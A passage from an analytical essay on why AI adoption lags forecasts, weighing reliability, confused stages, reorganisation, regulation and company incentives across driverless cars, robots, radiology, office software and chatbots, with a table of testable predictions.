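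At the software company whose engineers had to double their output, spending on AI rose far faster than output did. Use of AI can therefore intensify much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples would suggest, while its effect on output grows slowly enough to fit their theory.

### Which explanation fits which case

Poor reliability accounts for most of the delay in driverless cars and humanoid robots, and company incentives made the targets for both more extreme. Confusion of stages best fits the carmakers' launch dates. In radiology, the main obstacles are payment rules, liability and the parts of the job that do not involve reading images. Slow reorganisation most plausibly explains why wide use of office software has not raised earnings at more companies. Chatbots faced few of these obstacles, so AI companies' revenue could exceed even optimistic forecasts.

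The explanations make different predictions for the next few years.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robots spread task by task, soon after human interventions become rare | Robots reach 99.9% at a competitive cost, but customers still do not buy them |
| Confused stages | Forecasts based on repeat orders are much more accurate than those based on demonstrations | Both kinds of forecast are equally early |
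| Reorganisation | Companies built around AI gain more than older ones with the same tools, and profits follow use by several years | Older companies gain as much without changing how they work |
| Law and trust | Use jumps when a rule changes and differs between places with different rules | Medicare pays for readings by software alone, but hospitals still do not use it |
| Incentives | Companies miss their dates more often than independent forecasters do | Both miss by similar amounts |

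Driverless cars offer one of the best tests of whether regulation or reliability delays deployment, because the same company can run the same software under different rules. If Tesla's paid rides grow quickly in Texas but not in California, regulation is probably the cause. If growth stalls in both states whenever the cars need more human help, reliability is the better explanation.

For office software, the most informative measure would be the time between the release of a new capability and a change in what companies produce with it. If AI is taking over integration work, that delay should shrink with each generation of models. If the delay stays at several years while the models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the main limits on deployment are outside the technology.
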